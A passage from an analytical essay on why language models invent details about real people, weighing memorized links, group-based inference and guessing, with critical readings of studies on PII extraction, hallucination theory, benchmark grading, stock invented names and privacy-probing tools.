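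Their main example is a question about which academic society a named computer scientist joined in 2020. The right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The correct fact is on Wikipedia, so it was very probably in the model's training data. "Computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy, a ratio of about eight to one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on what is typical of the profession.

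That is plausible, but the researchers' figures also support another reading. The scientist's name has an overlap of 0.0006 with the ACM and 0.0002 with the Academy, so the name also appears more often with the wrong answer. The model may have answered with the ACM because of the profession, the texts about this person, or both. The same ambiguity affects the whole test, because the terms taken from each question include the person's name. The test does show that strong associations make models confident when they are wrong. To show that the associations are with the group rather than the individual, the researchers would need to score the name and the profession separately across all the wrong answers.

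*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested the somewhat newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The models had to choose between the two names. They chose wrongly 2.5% to 37% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%.

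Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. Claude, set to reason only a little, answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong person. In those cases, it had stored the relevant facts but didn't use them. The models weren't simply choosing the more famous scientist, since they made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was better known. Hu and colleagues suspect that associations with institutions, awards or fields led to the errors, but they did not measure these associations.

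If that is right, the inference view needs a small correction. Its usual assumption is that a model infers because it has nothing stored. In these tests, models had the facts and an association probably determined the answer anyway, so a detail that follows a group pattern doesn't show that the model has nothing stored about the person.

### Contact details that a name makes guessable

Email addresses and phone numbers should be the hardest case for the inference view, since no group pattern predicts a phone number. They are also what privacy researchers have tested most. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many apparent leaks are guesses from the prompt. They measure how much of a detail s the prompt p already contains:

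c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) ÷ length of s

LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the two strings share, ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation. The score for an email address is the length-weighted average of the scores for the part before the @ sign and the domain (without its ending).

Suppose the prompt is "The email of Ana Example is" and her address is her name at Gmail. The prompt contains all of "anaexample", which scores 1, and four of the five letters of "gmail", which scores 0.8, because "mail" is part of "email". The overlap is (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) ÷ 15, or 0.93. If her address were "office7" at the domain "firmx", the prompt would share only "of" with the first part and a single letter with the second, so the overlap would be (2 + 1) ÷ 12, or 0.25. A model that produces this address almost certainly did not guess it from the prompt.

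Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights, all trained on a public collection of web text. They extracted from this text nearly 49,000 sets of a name, email address and phone number, in 32 languages. Some prompts reproduced the 100 tokens that came before the detail in the training text. Others gave only the name, or the name and the person's other contact detail. The largest model recovered the following.

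| Prompt | Detail | Correct answers | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding text | Email address | 527 | 1.08% |
| Preceding text | Phone number | 118 | 0.23% |
| Name, with or without the other detail | Email address | 172 | 0.06% |
| Name, with or without the other detail | Phone number | 12 | under 0.01% |

Even these few successes depended on the cues. When the researchers prompted the model with the preceding text, the average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell to almost zero in all 32 languages.

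The phone numbers were guessable, often because the prompt contained a fax number or an extension that differed by a digit or two. The 12 numbers that the model recovered without the preceding text were all Russian, and each person's email address, which was in the prompt, contained the digits. Of the 172 email addresses, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the owner's name in a common format.

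A model can memorize an address that happens to contain its owner's name, so a low hit rate at low overlap doesn't rule out memorization. For a stronger test, Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 further cases and removed any address that the models had seen. At each level of overlap, the model recovered these unseen details about as often as the ones from its training text, so storage can explain little of its success. Most earlier work on leaks lacked this baseline.

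They also repeated the test on the Enron emails with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Prompts that gave only a person's name produced 28 correct email addresses, half of them at general providers such as Hotmail.

The rates are a poor guide to current models. The three multilingual models are small and follow the designs of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The number of addresses recovered from the preceding text rose with model size, from 111 to 364 to 527, which suggests that larger models store more. The number recovered from the name did not rise with size (about 190, 114 and 172), as one would expect if those addresses were guesses. Recent models can also store far more, as Calderon and colleagues' test on little-read Wikipedia pages showed. Luo and colleagues did not study the later training that turns a model into an assistant, which can add personal data or teach the model to withhold it.

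The type of detail matters too. Web pages may print somebody's phone number once but repeat the person's employer or co-authors many times. Shao and colleagues found that models did far better on Wikipedia facts than on email addresses, even when the paired items appeared together about as often in the training data. So the study is good evidence that old, small models rarely link a name to contact details, but much weaker evidence about relational facts in current models. Newer models still need the control because they are presumably better at guessing from cues. A correct address in their output calls for the same comparison with people absent from the training data.

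### When the group has eight members

Defenders of the stored-links view can reply that a "group" may be very small. Millions of people have Portuguese surnames, so a rule about them reveals almost nothing about Ana. But suppose she is one of eight consultants at Firm X, six of whom studied at the same university. A model trained on the firm's staff pages may learn that its consultants come from that university. If it names that university when asked where Ana studied, it has a 75% chance of being right, compared with 1% for a blind guess among a hundred equally likely universities. The answer is fairly good evidence about her, even though the model has no record of her degree.

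This also blurs the causal test of whether any text about Ana contributed to the detail. If the training text had left Ana out, the rule about Portuguese surnames would be the same, but the rule about Firm X would lose roughly an eighth of its support. In the extreme case, only one person has a given full name, so the group has one member and a pattern about it is a stored link.

Such blurring is likely because models learn general patterns before links to individuals. Early in training, the models of Zucchet and colleagues relied little on the name and mainly on the words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "works for". When some people appeared much more often than others, the models began learning about individuals sooner but learned more slowly about the rare ones. Real training text is extremely uneven in how often it mentions people, so a model may have learned a great deal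 about famous marine biologists as individuals while still treating Ana as a typical employee of Firm X. Wang and colleagues varied the strength of their surname rule but kept everything else fixed, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when fewer people share a surname.

However, the model can apply a pattern about Firm X to Ana only if it connects her with the firm. If the user wrote "Ana Example of Firm X", the prompt made the connection, and the answer is evidence only of what the model has stored about the firm. If the user gave only her name and the model falsely named one of the firm's consultants as her co-author, the model has probably stored the link between Ana and her employer, and the false detail would be evidence of that true fact.

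Such a link may be little more than an association between words that often appear together. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which a model that had learned mostly word co-occurrence could answer simple questions about new facts, but did poorly on questions that required reversing a fact or combining two.

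## The view that invented details are mostly guesses

On the guessing view, a model that names a husband for Ana Example usually has no stored link between her and that name, and no cue strong enough to settle the answer. It still has to put some name after "Ana's husband is", so it produces a likely one, and the reader learns nothing about Ana.

According to the guessing view, most confabulated details carry no information about the person they describe. Suppose a model is asked for the name of Ana's husband and answers "João", the name of 4% of Portuguese men of about her age. If it would have given that answer just as often had she married someone else, the chance that it is true remains 4%. Now suppose the model did pick up some trace of the marriage in training, so that it answers "João" 60% of the time if that is the truth and 5% of the time if it isn't. The chance then rises to (0.04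 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.05), or one in three. Some details of the first kind will still be true, especially when the value is a common one, but not because of anything the model stored about the person.

### Why a model trained only on true sentences still makes errors

Kalai and colleagues give the best theoretical argument for this view. They prove that even if every sentence in the training text is true, a model that learns the language of that text well will still produce falsehoods.

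Their proof starts with an easier task than writing, which is sorting true statements from false ones. Half of the statements in the test come from the same source as the training text and are true. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting. It labels a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. A model that hardly ever writes falsehoods must give them very low probabilities, and that would make it good at sorting. So a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

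error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of true statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it labels true and how often those statements really occur.

A model could avoid the bound by being badly calibrated. A model that always answered "I don't know" or only repeated its training documents would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of the language. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training drives δ, the measure of miscalibration, towards zero. When δ is large, simply scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would reduce the training loss.

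A model cannot tell true statements from false ones about a birthday it has never seen, however capable it is. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often this situation arises. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species recorded only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet in the notebook. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears there only once, perhaps in an obituary, then about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A calibrated model writes about such people equally often and will get nearly all of their birthdays wrong, so it should err on at least about 20% of birthday statements.

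With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, small corrections in the exact theorem lower the bound from 20% to about 18%, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner can reach an error rate of almost exactly 20%, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

The 20% is an average over everyone whose birthday comes up. Models seldom get Einstein's wrong, while a date for Ana, whose birthday appears on no page, would be wrong 364 times out of 365. The model may also answer "I don't know", but a calibrated model gives that answer only as often as it appears in the training text, and few people write that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

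The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to all the others, so nothing else in the text helps predict it and a guess can't carry information about the person. Birthdays nearly meet this assumption, but employers and co-authors don't, because an employer is related to a person's profession and city, and a co-author to their field. The theorem therefore makes the guessing view plausible for relational facts but doesn't establish it.

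### Why models answer instead of declining

While developers are training a model further to turn it into an assistant, they could teach it to decline to answer when it lacks the relevant information. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages them from doing so.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p, which always beats zero. The best strategy is to answer every question, however poor the odds. Now let a wrong answer cost c points. The expected score of a guess becomes

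p − (1 − p) × c

Kalai and colleagues propose that we tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and set c = t/(1 − t). A guess then has a positive expected score exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for three details about Ana, assuming for illustration that a recalled employer is right 95% of the time. "I don't know" always scores 0.

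| Detail | Chance of being right | No penalty | c = 1 (t = 0.5) | c = 3 (t = 0.75) | c = 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday, guessed blindly | 0.3% | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| University, inferred from six of her eight colleagues | 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| Employer, recalled from a staff page | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

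Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, though its scale may rank "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains invented details.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute. It is less clear how far test scores shape the training of any particular model, and the paper has no experiment on that point. But recent results do suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts 3,000 factual questions to each model, in fields such as law, health and software, and reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

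rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures what the model does when it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Argon as lowest, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The GPT models and Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort, and the Gemini models ran at high effort.

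These differences don't depend only on how much the models have stored. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. On the current version, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures work out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, Carbon's answers were right about 93% of the time and Fable 5.1's about 76%. A confident sentence about a person may therefore deserve much more trust from one model than from another.

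The test is an imperfect guide to biographies because it covers professional subjects rather than the lives of little-known people. It also counts all wrong answers together, including mix-ups and inferences from a group, and counts lucky guesses as right.

Some grading has changed in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the firm's overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination a separate 5%. With these weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and 20% wrong gains from one more guess only if the guess has a better than 77% chance of being right.

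### Invented colleagues who come from the model

Even when a model is guessing a name, it often produces the same one repeatedly. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to invent experts, such as a marine biologist for a short biography or two co-authors of a paper. Each version received 30 prompts for a single expert, and most also received 30 for a pair. The same few invented characters kept appearing, though real people share their names.

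| Model family | Usual characters | Highest rate for the first name, single expert | Highest rate for both names, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen | 67% | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova | 93% | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss, with no regular partner | 23% | none |

When asked for a trio, Claude Opus 4 also added a third character, Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo, to the couple in 20% of its answers.

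Brzozowski and Chung write that the pairs occur together far more often than chance. That is doubtful for Sonnet 4, the Claude version with the highest pair rate. It used Vasquez in 60% of its answers about pairs and Chen in 30%, so both names would appear in 18% of answers by chance, and they appeared together in 23%. The evidence is better across all nine Claude versions, where both names appeared in about 26 answers, compared with the 13 or so expected if each version had picked them independently. So a model can have a real association between two names, much as the stored-links view supposes, even though the names belong to no actual pair of colleagues.

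The habits also change between model versions. Vasquez appeared in 66% of Sonnet 4's answers about a single expert but in only 6% of those from the later Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung take this as a sign that Anthropic suppressed the name on purpose. They have no direct evidence of that, and a change in the training data might have had the same effect.

These characters' names have since appeared as authors in publication records. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journal titles that have no entry in Crossref, the main register of scholarly publications. They found 1,655 records for papers supposedly published in these journals, mostly dated from 2020 to 2023, but Zenodo had registered 99% of them in March and April 2026, including 991 in March. They didn't search by author name, yet the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez,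 with 77 papers. One paper they found on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, lists both Vasquez and Aris Thorne as authors, although Claude tends to produce the first name and Gemini the second.

If pages like these enter the training text of later models, that text will include what look like scientific records naming Vasquez and Chen together. A search of it would then find documents that appear to support an invented collaboration. Anyone testing the stored-links view by counting co-occurrences would have to remove these documents first.

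The same habit could also produce a colleague for Ana. If a model says that she often publishes with Elena Vasquez, that is most likely because it gives this name to many people, just as models give "+1" as the phone number of almost anyone. Brzozowski and Chung didn't test this. They asked for fiction, and a question about a real researcher might produce other names. Invented references, for example, often credit real, prominent researchers. Counting the stock names among the wrong co-authors that models give for little-known researchers would show how common the habit is outside fiction.

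### A life written from a template

Renze had several OpenAI models draft her autobiography, with an entry for each day of the year, so they had to fill in a whole life instead of one name. The documented prompts contained a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for the day. They did not contain her memoirs or talks, which she later used to check the results.

Unsupported scenes built around a real employer, place or person made up 62% of the entries, though the share ranged from 43% to 82% depending on the rater. Another 108 entries had no connection to the record. The 12 scenes that the record supported were mostly well-known facts about her career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee, or stories she had told in public for years. So the models were most accurate about things their training text could have repeated many times,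 and made up the rest to fit the quotation.

The model's age doesn't seem to explain the result. Renze repeated the exercise for 60 of the days with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, and raters could corroborate none of the 120 new scenes. When she gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from her own writing and told it to use only supported material and to admit when it didn't know, raters could still corroborate only 10 of 60 scenes.

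This is strong evidence that models can fill a biography with guesses, but weak evidence about how often they do so when someone asks a plain question, because asking for a personal memory to illustrate a quotation is close to asking for fiction. The book also covers only one person's life.

Some of the contradicted details also resemble the truth. The entries falsely described Renze as an ocean-going sailor, but she has lived on a sailboat. They falsely included a car crash in her adulthood, but she had a serious one as a teenager. Other false details, such as her having children, have no such counterpart in the audit. The false premises also recurred in entries for different days, so repetition doesn't make a detail any less of a guess.

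### Guesses follow what the model has learned

The near misses point to the main limit of the guessing view. A model draws its guesses from a learned distribution that depends on everything the model associates with the prompt. Even the stock names have origins. Brzozowski and Chung cite a blogger who traced "Dr. Thorne" to a collection of science fiction book descriptions, in which the name occurs 204 times across 26 books. Further training may narrow the distribution. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a test in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards, which may partly explain why assistants return to the same few answers.

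There is no sharp line between a guess and an inference. If the cues raise the probability of the most likely value from 1% to 2%, the answer is effectively a guess, and if they raise it to 80%, it is an inference. Many details in a biography will fall in between. The husband's name João, for instance, would reflect which names are common among Portuguese men, and the reader would learn nothing more about Ana from it than from her surname.

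Even a wrong guess can reveal a stored link to a different fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a false title and a false year. One title was about boosting and online algorithms, another about interactive machine learning and the third about algorithms for learning and playing games. The question mentioned only his name and a dissertation, yet all three titles were in or near machine learning, his field. The models had probably stored the link between Kalai and his field, and made up titles to fit it.

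## Whether answers alone can tell a stored fact from an inference or a guess

Most people who want to know what a model has stored about them can only ask it questions, because they can't inspect its weights or search its training text. A single answer looks the same whether the model recalled, inferred or guessed it. But anyone can rephrase the question, or ask it about other people, and compare the answers. Researchers have built tests on this idea.

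### Comparing one name with others

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their personal data. A search engine can remove a link, but a language model has no list of what it holds about anyone, so it is unclear what there is to erase. To find out, Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, built a test called WikiMem. It covers 243 kinds of fact about people from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain. The test takes one fact at a time, such as Ana's employer:

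1. Write a sentence that states the fact ("Ana Example's employer is Firm X") and ten paraphrases of it.
2. In each sentence, replace the true value with each of 100 rivals, which are employers of other people in Wikidata.
3. Score how strongly the model ties each value to Ana's name.
4. Rank the values by score. If Firm X comes first, the model counts as having memorized the fact in that wording.

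The score builds on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which measures how unexpected the model finds a sentence. A value that the model gives a probability of 50% adds ln 2, or 0.7, to the NLL, and a value with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. For a name h and a value v, the score is

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]

Here h₀ is a neutral subject, "This person", and h′ stands for names that look like h. The first bracket measures how much more likely the value becomes when the person's name replaces "This person". A default answer becomes no more likely, so this baseline rules out defaults. The second bracket measures the same increase for a similar name, and subtracting it is meant to rule out inference from the name. Staufer sets α, the weight of this correction, to 1.

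The following table uses made-up probabilities for Ana.

| Value | After "This person" | After a similar name | After "Ana Example" | First bracket | Second bracket | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer: a famous software company | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Employer: Firm X | 0.001% | 0.002% | 2% | 7.6 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Nationality: Portuguese | 1% | 50% | 60% | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

The model gives the software company a higher probability than Firm X, but it would do that for anyone, so Firm X ranks first when the probabilities are compared with the baselines. "Portuguese" would look strongly associated with Ana if the neutral subject were the only baseline. Adding the similar name as a baseline removes nearly all of that association, which is the correct result because no page about Ana gives her nationality.

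When α is 1, the neutral subject cancels out of the formula, leaving

s(h, v) = average of NLL(h′, v) − NLL(h, v)

The test therefore relies entirely on the similar names. This works for default answers, which are about as likely after a similar name as after "This person". But the result depends heavily on which similar names the test uses. Staufer makes them by scrambling the original, for example turning "Jane Doe" into "Enaj Doe". A scrambled name may no longer suggest a gender or a language, and the score would then count guesses based on the real name as stored facts. If the name is only slightly misspelled, the model may treat it as a typing error and answer about the real person, and the test would then subtract a link it was supposed to find. The names of other real people with the same background would probably make a better control.

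Neither baseline rules out a mix-up. Rui Sample's name appears beside Ana's in several conference programmes, so a model may tie him to her far more strongly than to other Portuguese women. If so, the false statement that he is her co-author would get a high score. A statement crediting her with her namesake's translation prize would also score high. The score measures how specifically a model ties a value to a name, so it can be high even when the model has the wrong relation or has confused two people with the same name.

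Staufer also measures how decisively the true value wins. The lead Δ is its score minus the score of the best rival. If the best rival to Firm X scores 1.0, the lead is 5.9. The association strength is

z = (Δ − μ) ÷ σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same margin across all the candidates.

The study covered 15 open models, with between 410 million and 70 billion weights, and 200 people in Wikidata, half of them well known and half less so. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the true value first in 38.8% of the wordings for well-known people and 22.4% for the others. Random ranking would do so in about 1%. If a fact counts as memorized when any one of the eleven wordings succeeds, the rate for well-known people rises above 80%, so the estimate of how much the model has memorized depends heavily on the counting rule. Average strength grew with model size, from 2.73 to 3.77.

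The five properties in this test were occupation, languages, birthplace, gender and citizenship. None is a relational fact in the sense used here, and a name gives clues to most of them. The results show that a model's answers vary with the name, but they don't show whether the same is true for spouses or co-authors.

### A version for chat services

Companies that sell access to their models usually return only the text the model writes, sometimes with its probabilities, and don't let outsiders score a sentence of their choice. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) therefore turned the test into a completion task. The shorter paper by Staufer and colleagues reports on the same studies.

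Their tool, LMP2, gives the model a phrase that breaks off two letters into the last word, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and tells it to output only the corrected word. It sends the first two letters of the true value and 20 random pairs of letters, each in up to five wordings. For someone with one employer, that makes 105 questions. The tool then ranks the answers:

score(v) = 0.95 × c(v) ÷ c(max) + 0.05 × p(v)

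c(v) is the number of times the model gave the answer v, c(max) is the count for the commonest answer, and p(v) is the average probability of v after subtracting the result for a neutral subject, "Person". The tool also reports a confidence figure between 0 and 1, which is high when one answer dominates the rest.

This version has no similar-name baseline, and the neutral subject affects only the term with a weight of 5%. So an answer the model would give for anybody can still come first, as with the "+1" and "ambidextrous" answers mentioned earlier.

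Staufer and Morehouse compared the new method with the original on Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 well-known people. The table gives the share of wordings in which each method counted the fact as memorized.

| Property | WikiMem (with similar names) | Completion version (without) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6% | 54% |
| Languages spoken | 39% | 54% |
| Citizenship | 37% | 53% |
| Birthplace | 77% | 42% |
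| Occupation | 78% | 65% |

The two methods counted similar shares of the 5,478 sentences as memorized, 47% and 54%, but they often disagreed about individual sentences. Both counted 1,598 sentences as memorized, compared with about 1,390 expected if their results were independent.

Without the similar-name baseline, the figures rose for the three properties that names signal best and fell for the other two, birthplace and occupation. Staufer had suggested that safety training might explain the low figure for gender. A simpler explanation is that the baseline removed what a model could infer from the name, since a first name is enough to get most people's gender right. The methods differ in other ways too, and Staufer and Morehouse attribute the two falls to sensitivity to wording. Still, the pattern suggests that the baseline matters a great deal for details that names signal.

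### Famous people and people who don't exist

Staufer and Morehouse ran LMP2 on eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere Command A, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 4B. For each of 50 properties, they used 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Confidence was higher for famous people in all eight models, though the gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, Grok-3 scored highest at 0.54 and Ministral lowest at 0.16.

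The researchers take the gap in confidence as a sign that their method detects associations with real people, and it probably does to some extent. But two features of the test will have widened the gap. The researchers built the invented names by pairing first names and surnames from different countries, so that nobody was likely to have them. A Finnish first name with a Portuguese surname gives a model conflicting cues, unlike most famous people's names. An invented person also has no true employer whose first two letters the tool could send, so the model presumably received only random letters.

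Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o was very confident about famous people's net worth (0.85), but its precision, the share of selected answers that match the record, was only 0.01.

The results for dates look too good. Llama 3.1 8B reached a precision of 0.90 on birth dates, above GPT-5's 0.85. On baptism dates, seven of the eight models did at least as well as Llama's smaller rivals did on most other facts, and GPT-5 reached 0.95, even though few people's baptisms are on record. The scoring program accepted answers that a language-processing model rated as similar enough to the true value, and two different dates may well pass that test. A fully correct birth date would be good evidence of recall, but these figures don't show that the dates were correct.

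### What GPT-4o got right about 303 ordinary people

If someone has no Wikipedia page, only they can say what is true about them. Staufer and Morehouse had 303 adults from 19 EU countries use LMP2 with GPT-4o. Each participant entered their full name, chose three of the 50 properties, typed in the true values and judged the answers. Participants judged 45% of the top answers correct.

The next table sets some of these results beside GPT-4o's precision for famous people.

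| Detail | Famous people (precision) | EU residents (answers judged correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | 101 of 107 |
| Native language | 0.92 | 43 of 56 |
| Eye colour | 0.92 | 39 of 54 |
| Spouse | 0.75 | 1 of 6 |
| Mother | 0.62 | 1 of 10 |
| Employer | 0.37 | 1 of 7 |
| Sibling | 0.32 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-4o did nearly as well on residents as on famous people for gender, and somewhat worse for native language and eye colour. For relational facts, it went from fairly good on famous people to almost useless on residents. The samples are tiny, so no single row in the lower half of the table means much. One correct spouse out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%, and no correct siblings out of ten with a rate of up to about 30%.

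The answers are slightly more informative when combined. If GPT-4o had known the residents' families and employers as well as it knew those of famous people, it should have got about 16 of the 33 answers right, but it got 3. With answers about fathers, children, godparents and unmarried partners included, it got 5 of 54 right. The comparison with famous people is rough, because a program scored the answers about them, while the residents judged the answers about themselves.

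Universities are an exception, with 6 of 10 correct. LMP2 tends to cut longer answers to a single word, so some participants may have accepted the word "University" alone.

The paper's main result is that GPT-4o was right in 60% or more of cases for at least 11 of the 50 properties. The 11 include the number of people the participant has killed (right in 7 of 8 cases), for which the correct answer was presumably zero, and awards received (2 of 3).

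The samples are small because participants chose what to test. In a separate survey of 155 EU residents, people said they would worry most about a model producing their phone number, home or medical condition. Of the 303 people who used the tool, fewer than 3% chose phone number or medical condition and many chose hair colour, so the study has little evidence on the details that could do the most harm.

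Participants said that 87% of the outputs did not violate their privacy and 4% did, and they were unsure about the rest. "Neutral" was the most common reaction (68%), ahead of confusion (11%) and surprise (9%). Yet 72% said they would want to have the personal data that models generate erased or corrected. Some wrote that they should control the data, and others worried that it would contain many mistakes.

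### Whether being online or having a telling name helped

In the study, GPT-4o got right 60.8% of the details that participants had seen or put online, and 32.2% of the rest. This seems to favour stored links as the source of the correct answers, since a model can only recall what was in its training text.

But the details that people put online are often easy to guess. Participants said that their gender was online in 87% of cases, and GPT-4o could guess it from a first name. Occupation, field of work and academic degree are better tests, because they are often online and a name hardly predicts them. Participants reported that 56 of these 68 details were online, and GPT-4o got 7 of the 68 right. This is evidence against the idea that it had learned much about these people from the web. To find out whether GPT-4o does better on details that are online, the researchers would have to compare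 online and offline details of the same kind.

GPT-4o did much better on participants who thought that their name gave away their background. It was no more accurate for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common ones (50.0%). If GPT-4o had been recalling records, a rare name should have helped, because there would be fewer namesakes to confuse with the person. These results suggest that it was inferring its answers, at least for the traits that participants mostly tested.

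### The first two letters of the right answer

The accuracy figures have a more basic problem, because LMP2 gives the model the first two letters of the true value. If Ana has blue eyes and uses the tool, five of its questions to GPT-4o include the phrase "Ana Example's eye color is bl". Almost no answer fits except "blue" or "black", so GPT-4o could complete the phrase without any stored information about her.

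The random letters don't balance this out. LMP2 builds them from a consonant and a vowel, in either order, or from two vowels, so they can never be "bl", "br" or "gr". A question therefore ends in the first letters of "blue", "brown" or "green" only if that is the user's own eye colour. Ana's other 100 questions end in pairs like "ka" or "ot". If the answers to those are scattered over many words, five replies of "blue" may be enough to put it first, because the ranking depends almost entirely on counts. If most of those answers are "brown", "brown" will rank first instead.

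The published figures don't show which of these happened. In some cases, the two letters clearly weren't enough to determine the answer. "Right", "left" and "ambidextrous" all start differently, but only 1 of 17 answers about handedness was correct, presumably because "ambidextrous" dominated the other options. Participants judged just 2 of 44 birth dates correct, although the tool had sent two of the digits.

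Staufer and Morehouse considered whether GPT-4o was merely guessing. They reasoned that a guesser would answer "brown" for everyone, since brown is the most common eye colour in the world, and would do badly on people with blue eyes. Accuracy stayed fairly high for the less common values, so they argue that naive guessing is an unlikely explanation. They call the analysis exploratory and accept that GPT-4o may have used cues in the names. But a guesser shown the first letters of the answer, such as "bl", would also get both blue and brown eyes right, so the check can't separate knowledge of a person from a hint in the question.

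The appendices don't resolve this, because every check included the beginnings of true values. The researchers varied the number of random letter pairs from 0 to 50, using Llama 3.1 8B and famous people, and the share of facts that counted as memorized stayed between 53.0% and 54.1%. They conclude that 20 pairs are enough. But the random pairs are there to give wrong answers a chance, and the result was almost the same without them, when the model was given only the beginnings of true values.

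A simple control would be to enter the 100 invented names with randomly chosen eye colours. If the tool reported "blue" for most of the names assigned blue eyes, the letters would be responsible, since the model can't have learned the eye colours of people who don't exist. The same control would help with relational facts, because "Ma" is a strong hint if somebody's mother is called Maria.

For now, the accuracy figures for traits with few possible values, such as eye colour, hair colour and sexual orientation, are best read as upper limits. This objection applies less to the weak results for relational facts, because the model got those wrong even with the hint.

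### One researcher checks his own biography

LMP2 produces single words, but chatbots usually answer questions about a person with a whole biography. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the mistakes himself. He is a software engineering researcher who knows of nobody else with his name, which rules out mix-ups with a namesake. In his results table, 13 of the 33 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no factual errors. Grok-4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

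Many of the errors were false affiliations, including the University of Bordeaux, Paris-Saclay and EPFL. Five models each gave him a different research group that was invented or not his, such as a "Software Improvement Technology research group". Grok-4 named the wrong doctoral supervisor. Four models gave him false postdoctoral positions, including ones at McGill and Gothenburg. His real one was at TU Darmstadt.

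All the false research groups fit the researcher's field, just as the false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation fit Kalai's. But no two models named the same group, as one would expect if each was making up a suitable name. Some other errors look like real connections in the wrong role. One model credited him with a software tool that was the work of his former students alone, and another with a tool called AstOrGen, which is not his, although he did write one called Astor. One false postdoctoral position was at Rennes, where he took his doctorate.

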